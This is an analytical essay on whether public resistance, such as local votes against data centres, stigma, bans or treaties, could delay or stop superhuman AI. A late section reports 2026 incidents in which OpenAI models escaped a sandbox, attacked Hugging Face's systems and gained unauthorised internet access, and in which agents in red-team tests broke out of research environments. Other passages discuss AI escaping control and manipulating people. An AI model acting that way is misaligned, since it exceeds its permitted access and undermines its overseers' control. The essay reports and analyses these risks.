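The federal government supports the industry. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for large data centres, and he has continued to support them despite the polls. According to The Conversation, days after the midterms he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

The industry also has far more money than its opponents. The activist group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 trying to defeat the November measures. Elon Musk spent $474 million on the midterms, according to Capital B, but it went to Republicans and conservative groups as well as candidates who favoured AI. Money had little visible effect on the local votes. It may have more effect in Congress or a state capital, where a company has to persuade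 fewer people.

Meanwhile, Pew found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). In the same survey, only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that majorities also thought AI was advancing too quickly.

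People who use AI often are less pessimistic about it. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. If using AI made people more favourable, concern should have fallen as use spread, other things being equal, but Pew's figures have hardly moved since 2023. Perhaps people who already liked AI were more likely to take it up, or bad news cancelled out the effect of good experiences. Either way, most public resistance has not involved refusing to use AI, and many people who would vote against a data centre help to fund one through their subscriptions.

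### Is opposition to AI a moral panic?

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that much public alarm about AI is a moral panic, and that it helps the companies it targets. The sociologist Stanley Cohen wrote in 1972 that a moral panic begins when the media exaggerate a minor incident. Politicians and other public figures then condemn some group as a threat to society, experts offer remedies, and the authorities impose controls that may outlast the fear. Cohen's example was British alarm over fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers.

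Luccioni and LaCroix think the alarm over AI differs from Cohen's cases in two ways. The people spreading it include the heads of the leading AI companies, and its target is an imaginary machine with a will of its own. They trace the confusion to the word "AI", which covers chatbots, small programs that read medical scans, and superintelligent machines that do not exist. Protesters who attack all of these as one thing make it seem more real and powerful. Companies benefit from the alarm because a product that could end civilisation looks like a good investment. Expensive safety rules can also keep out smaller competitors, and talk of runaway machines draws attention away from pollution, lost jobs and the use of artists' work without payment.

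One of their examples is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents turned a security failure by OpenAI into a story about unpredictable machines. They are right that a company remains responsible for what its software does. But investigators also needed to explain the agents' behaviour, and holding OpenAI liable would not require ignoring it.

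Luccioni and LaCroix's thesis fits only part of the resistance. Most opponents of data centres talk about water, energy and their neighbourhoods, concerns that they consider reasonable responses to real harm. The industry also spent heavily to defeat the November measures, which would be odd if it welcomed the opposition. Concern about AI has stayed at about half of American adults for more than three years, while the panics Cohen studied tended to flare up and fade.

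The argument has a more basic gap when applied to the fear of superhuman AI. A panic is a fear out of proportion to the danger, so calling this fear a panic requires an estimate of the danger. Luccioni and LaCroix treat the danger as speculative and focus on who gains from talking about it. But companies can profit from true warnings, as smoke alarm makers do. Hinton and Bengio also warn of the danger, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks.

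Resistance can still help some companies, but more by reducing competition than by making AI sound powerful. According to the National Law Review, limits on new data centres protect the owners of existing ones from new rivals and may let them charge higher rents. Luccioni and LaCroix also claim that policies meant to govern "AI" must fail because the word has no clear meaning. Many of the new rules avoid that problem. New York's pause, for example, applies to any data centre above 50 megawatts, a threshold that inspectors can check without defining AI.

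## How much would resistance delay AI?

When opponents block a data centre, AI companies lose computing power they had counted on. How far this sets AI back depends mostly on how fast the rest of their computing power is growing. Suppose their computing power grows fivefold a year and opponents permanently remove a fifth of it. The companies are left with 80% of what they would have had, which must grow by a quarter to make up the loss. At fivefold growth that takes about 1.7 months, so everything they do afterwards happens that much later. Losing half would delay them by about five months.

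If resistance removes a share s of computing power, the rest has to grow by a factor of 1/(1-s) to catch up. At a continuous growth rate of g per year, the delay is therefore ln(1/(1-s))/g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For fivefold growth a year, g is ln 5, or about 1.61.

Resistance could instead lower the growth rate permanently. Computing power takes about 2.9 years to grow a hundredfold if it increases fivefold each year, and 6.6 years if it doubles each year. The slower rate therefore causes a delay of almost four years, and the next hundredfold increase would add almost four more. If growth stayed fivefold, opponents would have to remove 99.8% of the companies' computing power at once to cause the first of those delays. Lowering the growth rate would therefore delay AI far more than blocking individual projects.

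| Growth in computing power per year | Delay if a fifth is lost | Delay if half is lost | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 1.7 months | 5.2 months | 2.9 years |
| Fourfold | 1.9 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.9 months | 9.1 months | 5 years |
| Twofold | 3.9 months | 12 months | 6.6 years |

These figures assume that nobody replaces what is lost and that AI progress depends only on computing power. But developers also improve their software. If better software tripled what each chip can achieve every year, cutting the growth of computing power from fivefold to twofold would reduce combined growth from fifteenfold to sixfold. A hundredfold increase would then take 2.6 years instead of 1.7, a delay of less than one year rather than almost four. The delay would be somewhat longer in practice, because researchers need computing power to test new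 software.

### Growth that feeds on itself

AI capability may not grow exponentially if AI does more and more of the research that improves it. A simple equation for this case is dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), where x is AI capability, dx/dt is how fast it is rising, a sets the overall pace, and b measures how strongly each gain speeds up the next. If b is 0, growth is exponential. If b is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and capability would become infinite after a finite time.

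The time remaining is 1/(a·b·x^b), so removing a share s of x multiplies it by (1-s)^(-b). If b is 1, losing 20% of x multiplies the remaining time by 1.25. That adds two and a half years when ten years remain, three months when one year remains, and about a week when one month remains. Opponents therefore cause the most delay by acting early, whereas under exponential growth a given percentage loss causes the same delay whenever it happens. Even halving the overall pace, which doubles the time left, would add only a month if a month remained.

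The equation probably exaggerates the effect of closing data centres. Losing 20% of the chips would slow research, and by less than 20% if researchers can partly make up for the missing chips with better ideas. It would not reduce x by 20%, because existing models would stay just as capable.

### How fast computing power is growing

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Developers have outpaced that growth partly by training each model for longer and partly by using a larger share of the world's chips.

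The leading AI laboratories could still take a larger share of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. If local opposition caused a shortage, those two companies could outbid smaller customers for what was left. A 20% loss of computing power across the industry might therefore reduce the leading laboratories' supply by much less than 20%.

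This advantage will not last. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the total triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. They would then have few other customers to outbid. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and companies would have to more than double it annually to keep quadrupling their computing power without taking a larger share. Extending training runs beyond about nine months is also not worthwhile, and Epoch AI expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Growth may therefore slow whatever the public does, and each blocked project would then cause a longer delay.

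### How much capacity opponents have delayed

Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) compares the $68 billion in projects blocked or delayed between April and June with the $745 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest during 2026. Adding the $130 billion from the first quarter brings the total to $198 billion, or 27% of the year's expected investment. But a project's price covers several years of spending, so 27% is not the share of 2026 investment that was blocked or delayed.

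Developers also announce far more capacity than they build. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) counts 300 gigawatts of American capacity announced for 2027 to 2030, of which the consultancy expects only 121 to open in that period. AI companies lose no capacity if a council rejects a data centre that its developer would never have finished.

This explains why estimates for Texas differ so much. The state resumed issuing permits on 17 November, but Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new pause when she takes office in January. The research firm Cleanview estimates that her pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned development (Kump 2026, *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*). Rystad Energy expects the pause to delay about 3 gigawatts if it lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027.

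If the pauses continue for another year, Rystad Energy expects American capacity to be about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177, with most of the missing capacity online a year later. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a 4% loss delays it by about nine days. But Rystad expects developers to add only about 49 gigawatts in 2029 and 2030 together, and at that rate 7 gigawatts takes more than three months to build. Computing power grows faster than electricity supply because newer chips do more with each watt, so the delay to AI would probably fall between those two figures.

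Local bans on data centers have had little effect so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes an audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered about 21 gigawatts of data center capacity planned in areas with moratoriums. The audit excluded the state pause in Texas. Only 2.3 gigawatts were likely to be delayed, compared with 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. Most of the moratoriums did not cover the project's site or permit, or came at the wrong time to affect it.

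Later datacenter projects are more exposed to resistance. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) found that builders had already started on about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the twenty leading states, but had not started on most of the 62.2 gigawatts expected nationally in 2028.

In other forecasts, opponents have more influence. Goldman Sachs estimates that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres, according to Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora*. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 might open late because of power shortages, permits and local opposition. SemiAnalysis rejected claims of this kind in June. Over six months, its forecast of North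 American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% for sites the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they rent.

The estimates are partly compatible, because a project can open later than its developer announced but still when a more sceptical forecaster expected. Friction also causes much of the delay. Rystad Energy finds that slow construction alone pushes nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year, far more capacity than the pauses delay.

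### Where refused projects go

In May 2026 the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, voted six to one against advancing a proposed data centre on city land. In June the federal Bureau of Land Management approved a data centre on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. Kump reports that the bureau is considering at least 35 other applications related to data centres. West Virginia has gone further by exempting certified data centres from local zoning and noise rules, so its towns could not effectively copy the bans in Ohio.

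AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* describes a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis, but still affected the air and water of the people who had objected. Oxford Economics reports that large companies are also choosing remote sites to avoid opposition in big cities.

Some projects may go abroad. A consultant told Sunnucks that training centres were more likely to leave than those that process Americans' questions, because training a model does not require users nearby. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion data centre plan in Malaysia the day after the midterms, although it must have begun planning before the votes were counted. Foreign sites can meet resistance too. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Google had to halt work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry prompted an environmental review.

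These examples show that developers can move a project, but nobody seems to have tracked how many of all refused projects reopened elsewhere. Moving also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and a developer who changes sites may also have to find a new grid connection. Relocation therefore turns many permanent losses into temporary ones, which delay AI less than the formula for a one-off loss implies.

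Blocked reactors had a longer-lasting effect on nuclear power than blocked data centres have on AI, because reactor builders lost the chance to learn by building them. AI chip factories sell to the whole world, so a county that refuses a data centre does little to stop manufacturers from improving their chips. Since 2023, chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year.

Rules that raise the cost of every new site are more likely to slow growth than a ban in one place. Virginia will require large electricity users to commit for 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site. Rystad Energy considers such terms the lasting result of the backlash. But they mainly deter speculative developers, whose projects Rystad had already largely left out of its forecast.

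### Does refusing to use AI slow its improvement?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, because people and organisations change slowly. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt them around electric power, which took about forty years. Most of the delay they describe comes from the difficulty of adapting, but deliberate refusal would add to it.

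They also argue that slow adoption holds back development. Companies that make self-driving cars have to expand gradually, because they need experience on real roads and mistakes there can kill people. By the same reasoning, a hospital that refuses an AI system deprives its developers of a chance to find out where it fails.

AI research is an exception, because the developers are their own users. A laboratory can give its researchers a new model the day it is ready, and they can often tell within hours whether its code works. According to Globaia, METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up on well-specified tasks. The models mainly helped human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training.

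Surveys also suggest that AI makes its users more productive, but the size of the gain is uncertain. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR gives tentative reasons to think these answers are too high. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly speed up progress.

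Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this and still argue that faster progress on tasks with clear answers does not produce systems that work reliably in a hospital or a court. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it does not refute them. Refusal could therefore delay AI in medicine or law while having little direct effect on the use of AI to improve AI.

Resistance could delay AI indirectly by reducing the revenue that helps pay for computing power. According to Epoch AI, higher spending accounts for most of the growth since 2010 in the computing power used to train AI models. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

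A small boycott would make little difference while AI sales are growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025. If a boycott had taken away a fifth of it, growth at that rate would have made up the loss in about five weeks. Widespread refusal by employers would be more serious, because it could slow growth and discourage investors. If spending on training stopped growing and only chip performance per dollar kept improving, at 49% a year, a hundredfold increase in training computing power would take about 11.5 years instead of 2.9.

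Even then, research would continue. Epoch AI points out that companies can develop and train new models with a fixed amount of computing power. A laboratory that lost customers could also use the freed chips for research, for as long as it could afford to run them.

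## Could resistance stop a transition to superhuman AI?

Opponents can delay AI through temporary obstruction, but to stop superhuman AI they need a halt that covers every developer capable of building it and applies to development as well as deployment. The halt has to begin while people can still enforce it and last as long as the danger does. The halt to human cloning comes closest to meeting these conditions, but hardly anyone wants a clone, whereas many companies and governments want more capable AI.

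### How stigma could reach the laboratories

In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that a moral backlash could slow AI more than regulation could. He was considering whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would exist by 2043. He thought forecasters focused on how hard the technical problems were and assumed that money and talent would keep arriving.

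Miller expected the backlash to begin with events that make people angry. Lawyers, accountants and engineers who lost their jobs to AI would have the education, free time and savings to organise. Sex robots and pornographic fakes of real people would offend conservatives and feminists alike. Criminals might use AI to crash cars or guide drones. Stories since *Frankenstein* have taught people to fear such machines, so campaigners would only have to connect the old fear to new harm. Once many people considered AI evil, the stigma would spread in four steps:

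1. Researchers would find that friends, partners and parents were ashamed of them, and most could move to well-paid jobs in computer games or cybersecurity.
2. Investors would avoid AI companies, and a large corporation that owned an AI laboratory would see its share price fall until it sold or closed the laboratory.
3. Chip makers, cloud companies, banks and law firms would stop serving AI developers to protect their own reputations.
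4. Governments would find it easy to pass a ban, and citizens would report anyone who broke it, so the police would not need to watch every computer.

Miller's own comparisons suggest that this would be harder than he thought. Many investors avoid tobacco, gambling and weapons, as he points out, but companies in all three industries still find staff, money and suppliers. He also says that horror at poison gas in the First World War made it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only their use in war. A treaty against producing them did not follow until 1993.

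The first step also becomes less effective as AI takes over more of the research. A laboratory that lost most of its scientists today would struggle, but if AI agents could do most of the work, a few people who didn't mind the stigma could continue it. Stigma would therefore have to spread while laboratories still needed many people. So far, opponents have directed more anger at data centres than at researchers. Miller thought a backlash strong enough to slow AGI was fairly likely by 2043, but he gave no figure.

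### Would a ban need a police state?

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts thinks ordinary regulation could stop AI for decades. He was responding to people who feared the consequences of a long halt. Matthew Barnett had argued that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. The blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he thought that without AI there was a more than 50% chance that within a century people would be dead or their societies heading for collapse.

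No new nuclear plant was built in the United States from 1978 until 2023 because regulation made reactors too expensive, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger imagines someone in 1978 learning only that no plant would be built until 2023. They might have guessed that a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship was coming.

He also argues that one country's rules can stop progress worldwide. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, it does not usually reappear abroad. Bell Labs, for example, produced the transistor, information theory and the Unix operating system, but its research community fragmented after the American government broke up the Bell telephone company in the 1980s. Because copying a technology is much easier than inventing one, a country that stopped its own inventors could also deprive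 other countries of technology to copy.

This argument is weaker for AI now that leading researchers work in at least two rival countries, since closing the laboratories in San Francisco would leave DeepSeek's in Hangzhou open. Heninger also pointed out that governments could not easily distinguish AI developers' promises from the hype around other technologies. That is less reassuring now that companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing power and governments treat AI as a strategic industry.

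AI Impacts' historical evidence mostly concerns pauses of about 50 years. Heninger considers it useful for judging whether a pause could last 100 years, but much less useful for 1,000. Even Barnett accepted that gradually tightening regulation might hold AI back for 50 years. For longer periods, Heninger thinks persuasion matters more than force, because each generation has to convince the next that the ban is worth keeping. The Amish have managed this for more than a century, but their restrictions survive when a teenager leaves and buys a car, whereas a ban on superhuman AI could end worldwide if a single country abandoned it.

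### A forecast that defeats itself

Jedlička thinks that belief in a technological singularity could prevent one, because people who expect it may organise against it. The opposite happens in a bank run, when so many customers expect a bank to fail and withdraw their money that it does fail, even if it was sound.

Jedlička counts a reaction against AI as a social singularity only if it is powerful enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 probably fall short, because they have hardly affected what laboratories do. He mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and strikes in the creative industries as early signs, but says that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He expects them to grow if people's grievances go unanswered. Many of the workers now under threat are also highly skilled,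 so they may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation.

Jedlička leaves both the timing and the outcome open. A social singularity might prevent the technological one, or people might ignore the warnings until it was too late. Authorities might also suppress an uprising and protect the existing order for decades. He notes that revolutions have often surprised even their participants.

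One reason is that people often decide whether to act based on how many others are already acting. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whom Jedlička cites, illustrated this in 1978 with a crowd of 100 people. One person will riot whatever happens, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who was waiting for one rioter waits for two instead, nobody joins the first. A survey would find almost no difference between the two crowds. Concern about AI could therefore stay level in the polls for years and then suddenly turn into mass action.

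Expecting a singularity also motivates people who want one. Investors put money into AI partly because they expect it to transform the economy, and governments fund it because they fear falling behind. Jedlička acknowledges that people may respond to the prospect by speeding AI up. So far they have probably sped it up more than they have slowed it down, since opponents have delayed only a small part of the industry's construction.

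### Choosing not to build it

In 2010 David Chalmers restated Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as a series of steps, each of which depends on nothing getting in the way. He considered three kinds of obstacle: each improvement might be smaller than the last, skill at designing machines might not bring other abilities with it, and people or the machines themselves might not take the next step even though they could.

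Chalmers thought the last kind of obstacle was the most serious. It includes wars, accidents and energy shortages, but he considered people's motives a more likely obstacle. As superhuman AI approached, most people might stop wanting to build it, or some might use legal, financial or military means to stop others. He doubted that prevention could work indefinitely, and he thought it far from obvious that any obstacle would appear.

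Reluctance alone can stop the transition only if every capable developer shares it. If even one does not, someone has to stop that developer. Chalmers also suggested that machines somewhat more intelligent than people might decline to build their successors, perhaps because their designers had made them reluctant or because the successors would threaten their interests. That would prevent a runaway increase in machine intelligence, but the superhuman AI that some people objected to would already exist.

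When Chalmers discussed superhuman AI at West Point, the American military academy, somebody asked whether the government might try to prevent it because of the danger. The cadets and staff agreed that the government would not, because stopping American work would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first. One discussion is weak evidence of official policy, but it shows how a government could fear the technology and still pursue it.

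In *The Artilect War*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted a war over whether to build "artilects", his name for machines with godlike intelligence. "Cosmists", who want to build them, would fight "Terrans", who fear that artilects would exterminate humanity. De Garis, who was leading a project in China to build an artificial brain when he wrote the paper, expected peaceful opposition to fail because artificial brains would by then support the world's largest industry, and neither the American nor the Chinese military could let the other get ahead. He thought the Terrans would have to attack before the machines became too powerful, and that the Cosmists would know this and arm themselves.

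de Garis forecast billions of deaths in the late twenty-first century by extending a trend in the death tolls of major wars. He put the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million dead and the Second World War at 50 to 100 million, a rise of about 75-fold in 130 years. Another rise of the same size would give 5.6 billion deaths in a war around 2075. A few wars are a poor basis for such a forecast, though, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. He also reports that audiences at his talks split roughly evenly over whether to build artilects, but people can disagree deeply without going to war, as they did over nuclear power.

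His point about timing is more convincing, because opponents of AI would lose power if they waited until the machines could defeat them. But war would be a risky way to stop AI. The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb gave the United States a reason to hurry to build its own, and countries fighting over AI might hurry too.

### Fear and competition

Vinge thought competition would keep AI development going even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

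Whether he was right depends partly on what governments think they would gain. The table gives invented values for one country's possible results in a contest with a single rival, from 0 (catastrophe) to 10 (dominance).

| Who builds superhuman AI | Value if builders can control it | Value if nobody can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country | 10 | 0 |
| Only the rival | 1 | 0 |
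| Both countries | 3 | 0 |

If builders can control the AI, each country does better by building it, whatever the other does. Both therefore build it and each gets a payoff of 3, although each would have got 6 if neither had built it. If nobody can control the AI, a country never does better by building it than by refraining.

A government that is unsure and expects its rival to refrain should refrain too once it thinks the risk of losing control is above 40%. But if it expects its rival to build, it should build as well unless it is certain of disaster, because refraining would not make it safer. Both countries may therefore refrain out of fear, but only if each can tell that the other is refraining. The example assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If it did, a frightened government would have more reason to refrain.

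In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, 2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up research into the most dangerous forms of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he called "relinquishment". He thought that countries could learn to check on one another. His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The United States had concluded that these weapons took enormous effort to create but that other countries or terrorists could then copy them easily, so it would be safer if nobody developed them.

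Joy acknowledged that it would be difficult to check whether companies were obeying a ban. Inspectors could detect nuclear tests by measuring radioactivity, but companies would also use the new technologies for ordinary business. Inspectors would have to look closely to distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, and companies would want to protect their secrets. Joy also hoped that scientists would report employers who broke the rules. The Biological Weapons Convention, which he praised, is a weaker precedent than he suggested, because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it.

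In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) shared many of Joy's fears but rejected broad relinquishment as "economic suicide". He argued that a government could not cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because many groups were making things smaller for many different reasons. A ban, he thought, would drive the work underground, leaving it to terrorists and other irresponsible people.

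Kurzweil supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers might agree never to build machines that could reproduce in the wild, or might design them to depend on a secure central computer for their copying instructions. A similar rule for AI might forbid a system from redesigning itself without human approval while allowing most other research. That would redirect AI research, and it could prevent an intelligence explosion if every developer obeyed. Vinge had already objected that any rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

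Other critics doubted that a ban could reach everyone. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More asked Joy how he would stop every company, government and hidden group in the world. He called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and thought enforcing it would be frightening. In the IEET essay *Open the Future*, the futurist Jamais Cascio denies that the singularity is inevitable but warns against trying to prevent it directly. He says such efforts have repeatedly pushed powerful technologies into the hands of secretive government agencies, political movements and global corporations.

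The Soviet biological weapons programme supports this warning, but the pause on recombinant DNA research does not, since no scientist is known to have continued in secret. A hidden AI project would struggle to recruit staff, sell products or order thousands of chips without attracting attention. A government could overcome these difficulties far more easily than a terrorist group could, at least while leading models need enormous data centres.

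### Why one developer may be enough

If a country's nuclear reactors are similar, closing half of them roughly halves its risk of an accident, so campaigners reduce that risk even if they only partly succeed. Partial success may not help as much against superhuman AI. If one system could escape its developer's control and spread to computers around the world, closing nine laboratories out of ten would still leave everybody exposed to the tenth. The closures might delay such an escape and leave fewer chances for a mistake, but they would not confine the damage to countries that had allowed the research.

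This objection assumes that the first system to escape would be powerful enough to do worldwide harm. Chalmers pointed out that if a dangerous machine was not the first of its kind, other such machines might control it. But people could not count on safer machines arriving first, and building them would mean abandoning the halt.

Controlling hardware is the best practical way to restrict every developer. AI Impacts notes that at several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies can do cutting-edge work. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. A gigawatt data centre would also be hard to hide, because it uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

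The United States has used the concentration of the chip supply chain to restrict exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China since 2022. This shows that governments can control AI hardware to some extent. But the United States imposed the controls to stay ahead of China, and it kept building its own data centres. Chinese companies have continued to release capable models. A worldwide halt would have to limit the chips developers already own as well as new ones, because a laboratory can keep doing research with a fixed stock.

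Better algorithms would weaken any limit on hardware. Suppose training a superhuman model takes 100,000 chips and a treaty limits each developer to 10,000. If better algorithms triple what each chip can do every year, a developer can train the model within the limit after just over two years. If the improvement is only 30% a year, it takes almost nine.

Heninger expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long pause, because money and talent would move to other industries. That is plausible if the ban ends most research, but less likely if companies can still work on smaller models. Negotiators would then have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict some of the research. New methods are much easier to hide than data centres, and Joy pointed out that people can copy ideas freely once they are known.

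### Whether opponents would lose power over time

The 2024 dockworkers' strike worked because American ports could not operate without dockworkers. As companies replace more workers with AI, strikes will do less damage. One reader of Miller's essay feared that most people would realise AI threatened their jobs only shortly before it could do them. By then it might be too late to bargain.

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how such a loss of power might happen gradually. In their argument, as summarised by Jedlička, who also criticises it, companies would replace workers with AI, and then the people who make economic decisions. AI-generated material would come to dominate culture, and some of it might manipulate people by exploiting their weaknesses. The state might work efficiently with little democratic participation, while security forces used AI to contain any revolt. Institutions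 would slowly stop serving people without anyone needing to seize power.

Cultural resistance depends on shared values. If people learned many of their opinions from AI systems, those systems could weaken the objections that might have stopped AI. People could also become attached to AI. Jedlička cites a 2026 study in which children formed strong bonds with robots within days, although the robots could not speak. He expects similar attachments, along with jobs that depend on the industry, to create a group of "AI-loyalists" who would oppose a halt. He also suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI might predict social unrest that people could not, and perhaps steer it.

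But Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues portray society as too passive. People who feel something is taking away their freedom often try to get it back, and an AI system that told them what to do might provoke that reaction. The American polls give him some support, since concern about AI has not fallen as more people have used it. Reliance on AI could still make a ban harder to accept, since many people who distrust AI would have to give up a tool they use at work.

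### What caused OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI interrupted work on its most advanced models twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) linked the August pause to the cyberattack that followed the escape.

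OpenAI began the next pause in September, after a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*, the model got answers from another company's chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links the pause to agents that had explored government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI had not authorised the online activity in either account.

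During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had left a few services connected for tasks such as record-keeping, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. The company fixed the flaws it found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access, using stored copies of web pages.

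These reports point to security incidents that OpenAI investigated and to weaknesses it found in its own tests. None says that protesters or voters caused the pauses. Business Standard says that the incidents, along with warnings from within the industry, pushed the safety debate into the mainstream, so the same events at least partly caused public concern. Voters did not decide the local data centre measures until November, after training had resumed.

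Public opinion may still have had an indirect influence. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position has to worry about customers, courts and regulators, but these reports do not show how much such worries mattered.

The pauses directly affected development, which campaigns against data centres have rarely done. But they are a weak precedent for a halt. They applied only to OpenAI, although cash.ch reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also broken into other companies' systems during tests. The September pause was meant to make further training safer, and OpenAI intended to continue, as did the biologists who stopped their recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, announced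 later in October that they had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. By then the models had been training for about three weeks.

A more serious accident could lead to a longer pause, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power in several countries. An accident would help only if the AI system did visible harm while people could still shut it down. The incidents of 2026 met that condition, and they interrupted OpenAI's training for days or weeks.

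### What governments want

The American government has given little sign of wanting a halt. Jedlička notes that the Trump administration sees the AI industry as critical to American leadership and military dominance, and that China also spends heavily on AI research, partly for military purposes. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. The European Union has stricter laws, but most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

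China's government could probably stop its own companies more easily than the American government could. Jedlička points to the Communist Party's tight control over the economy and public debate. That control also makes it harder for Chinese citizens to start a movement against AI, so a halt in China would be more likely to begin with leaders who feared losing control than with public protest.

American and Chinese officials have discussed the risks of AI since 2024, when they held talks in Geneva. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement limited one use of AI but did not restrict how capable either country could make its models.

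A worldwide halt would require the United States and China to accept limits on development and let others check their compliance. They would also need the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which supply much of the equipment, chips and memory, to restrict sales. American voters could press their government to seek such an agreement, but they have no vote over whether China accepts it.
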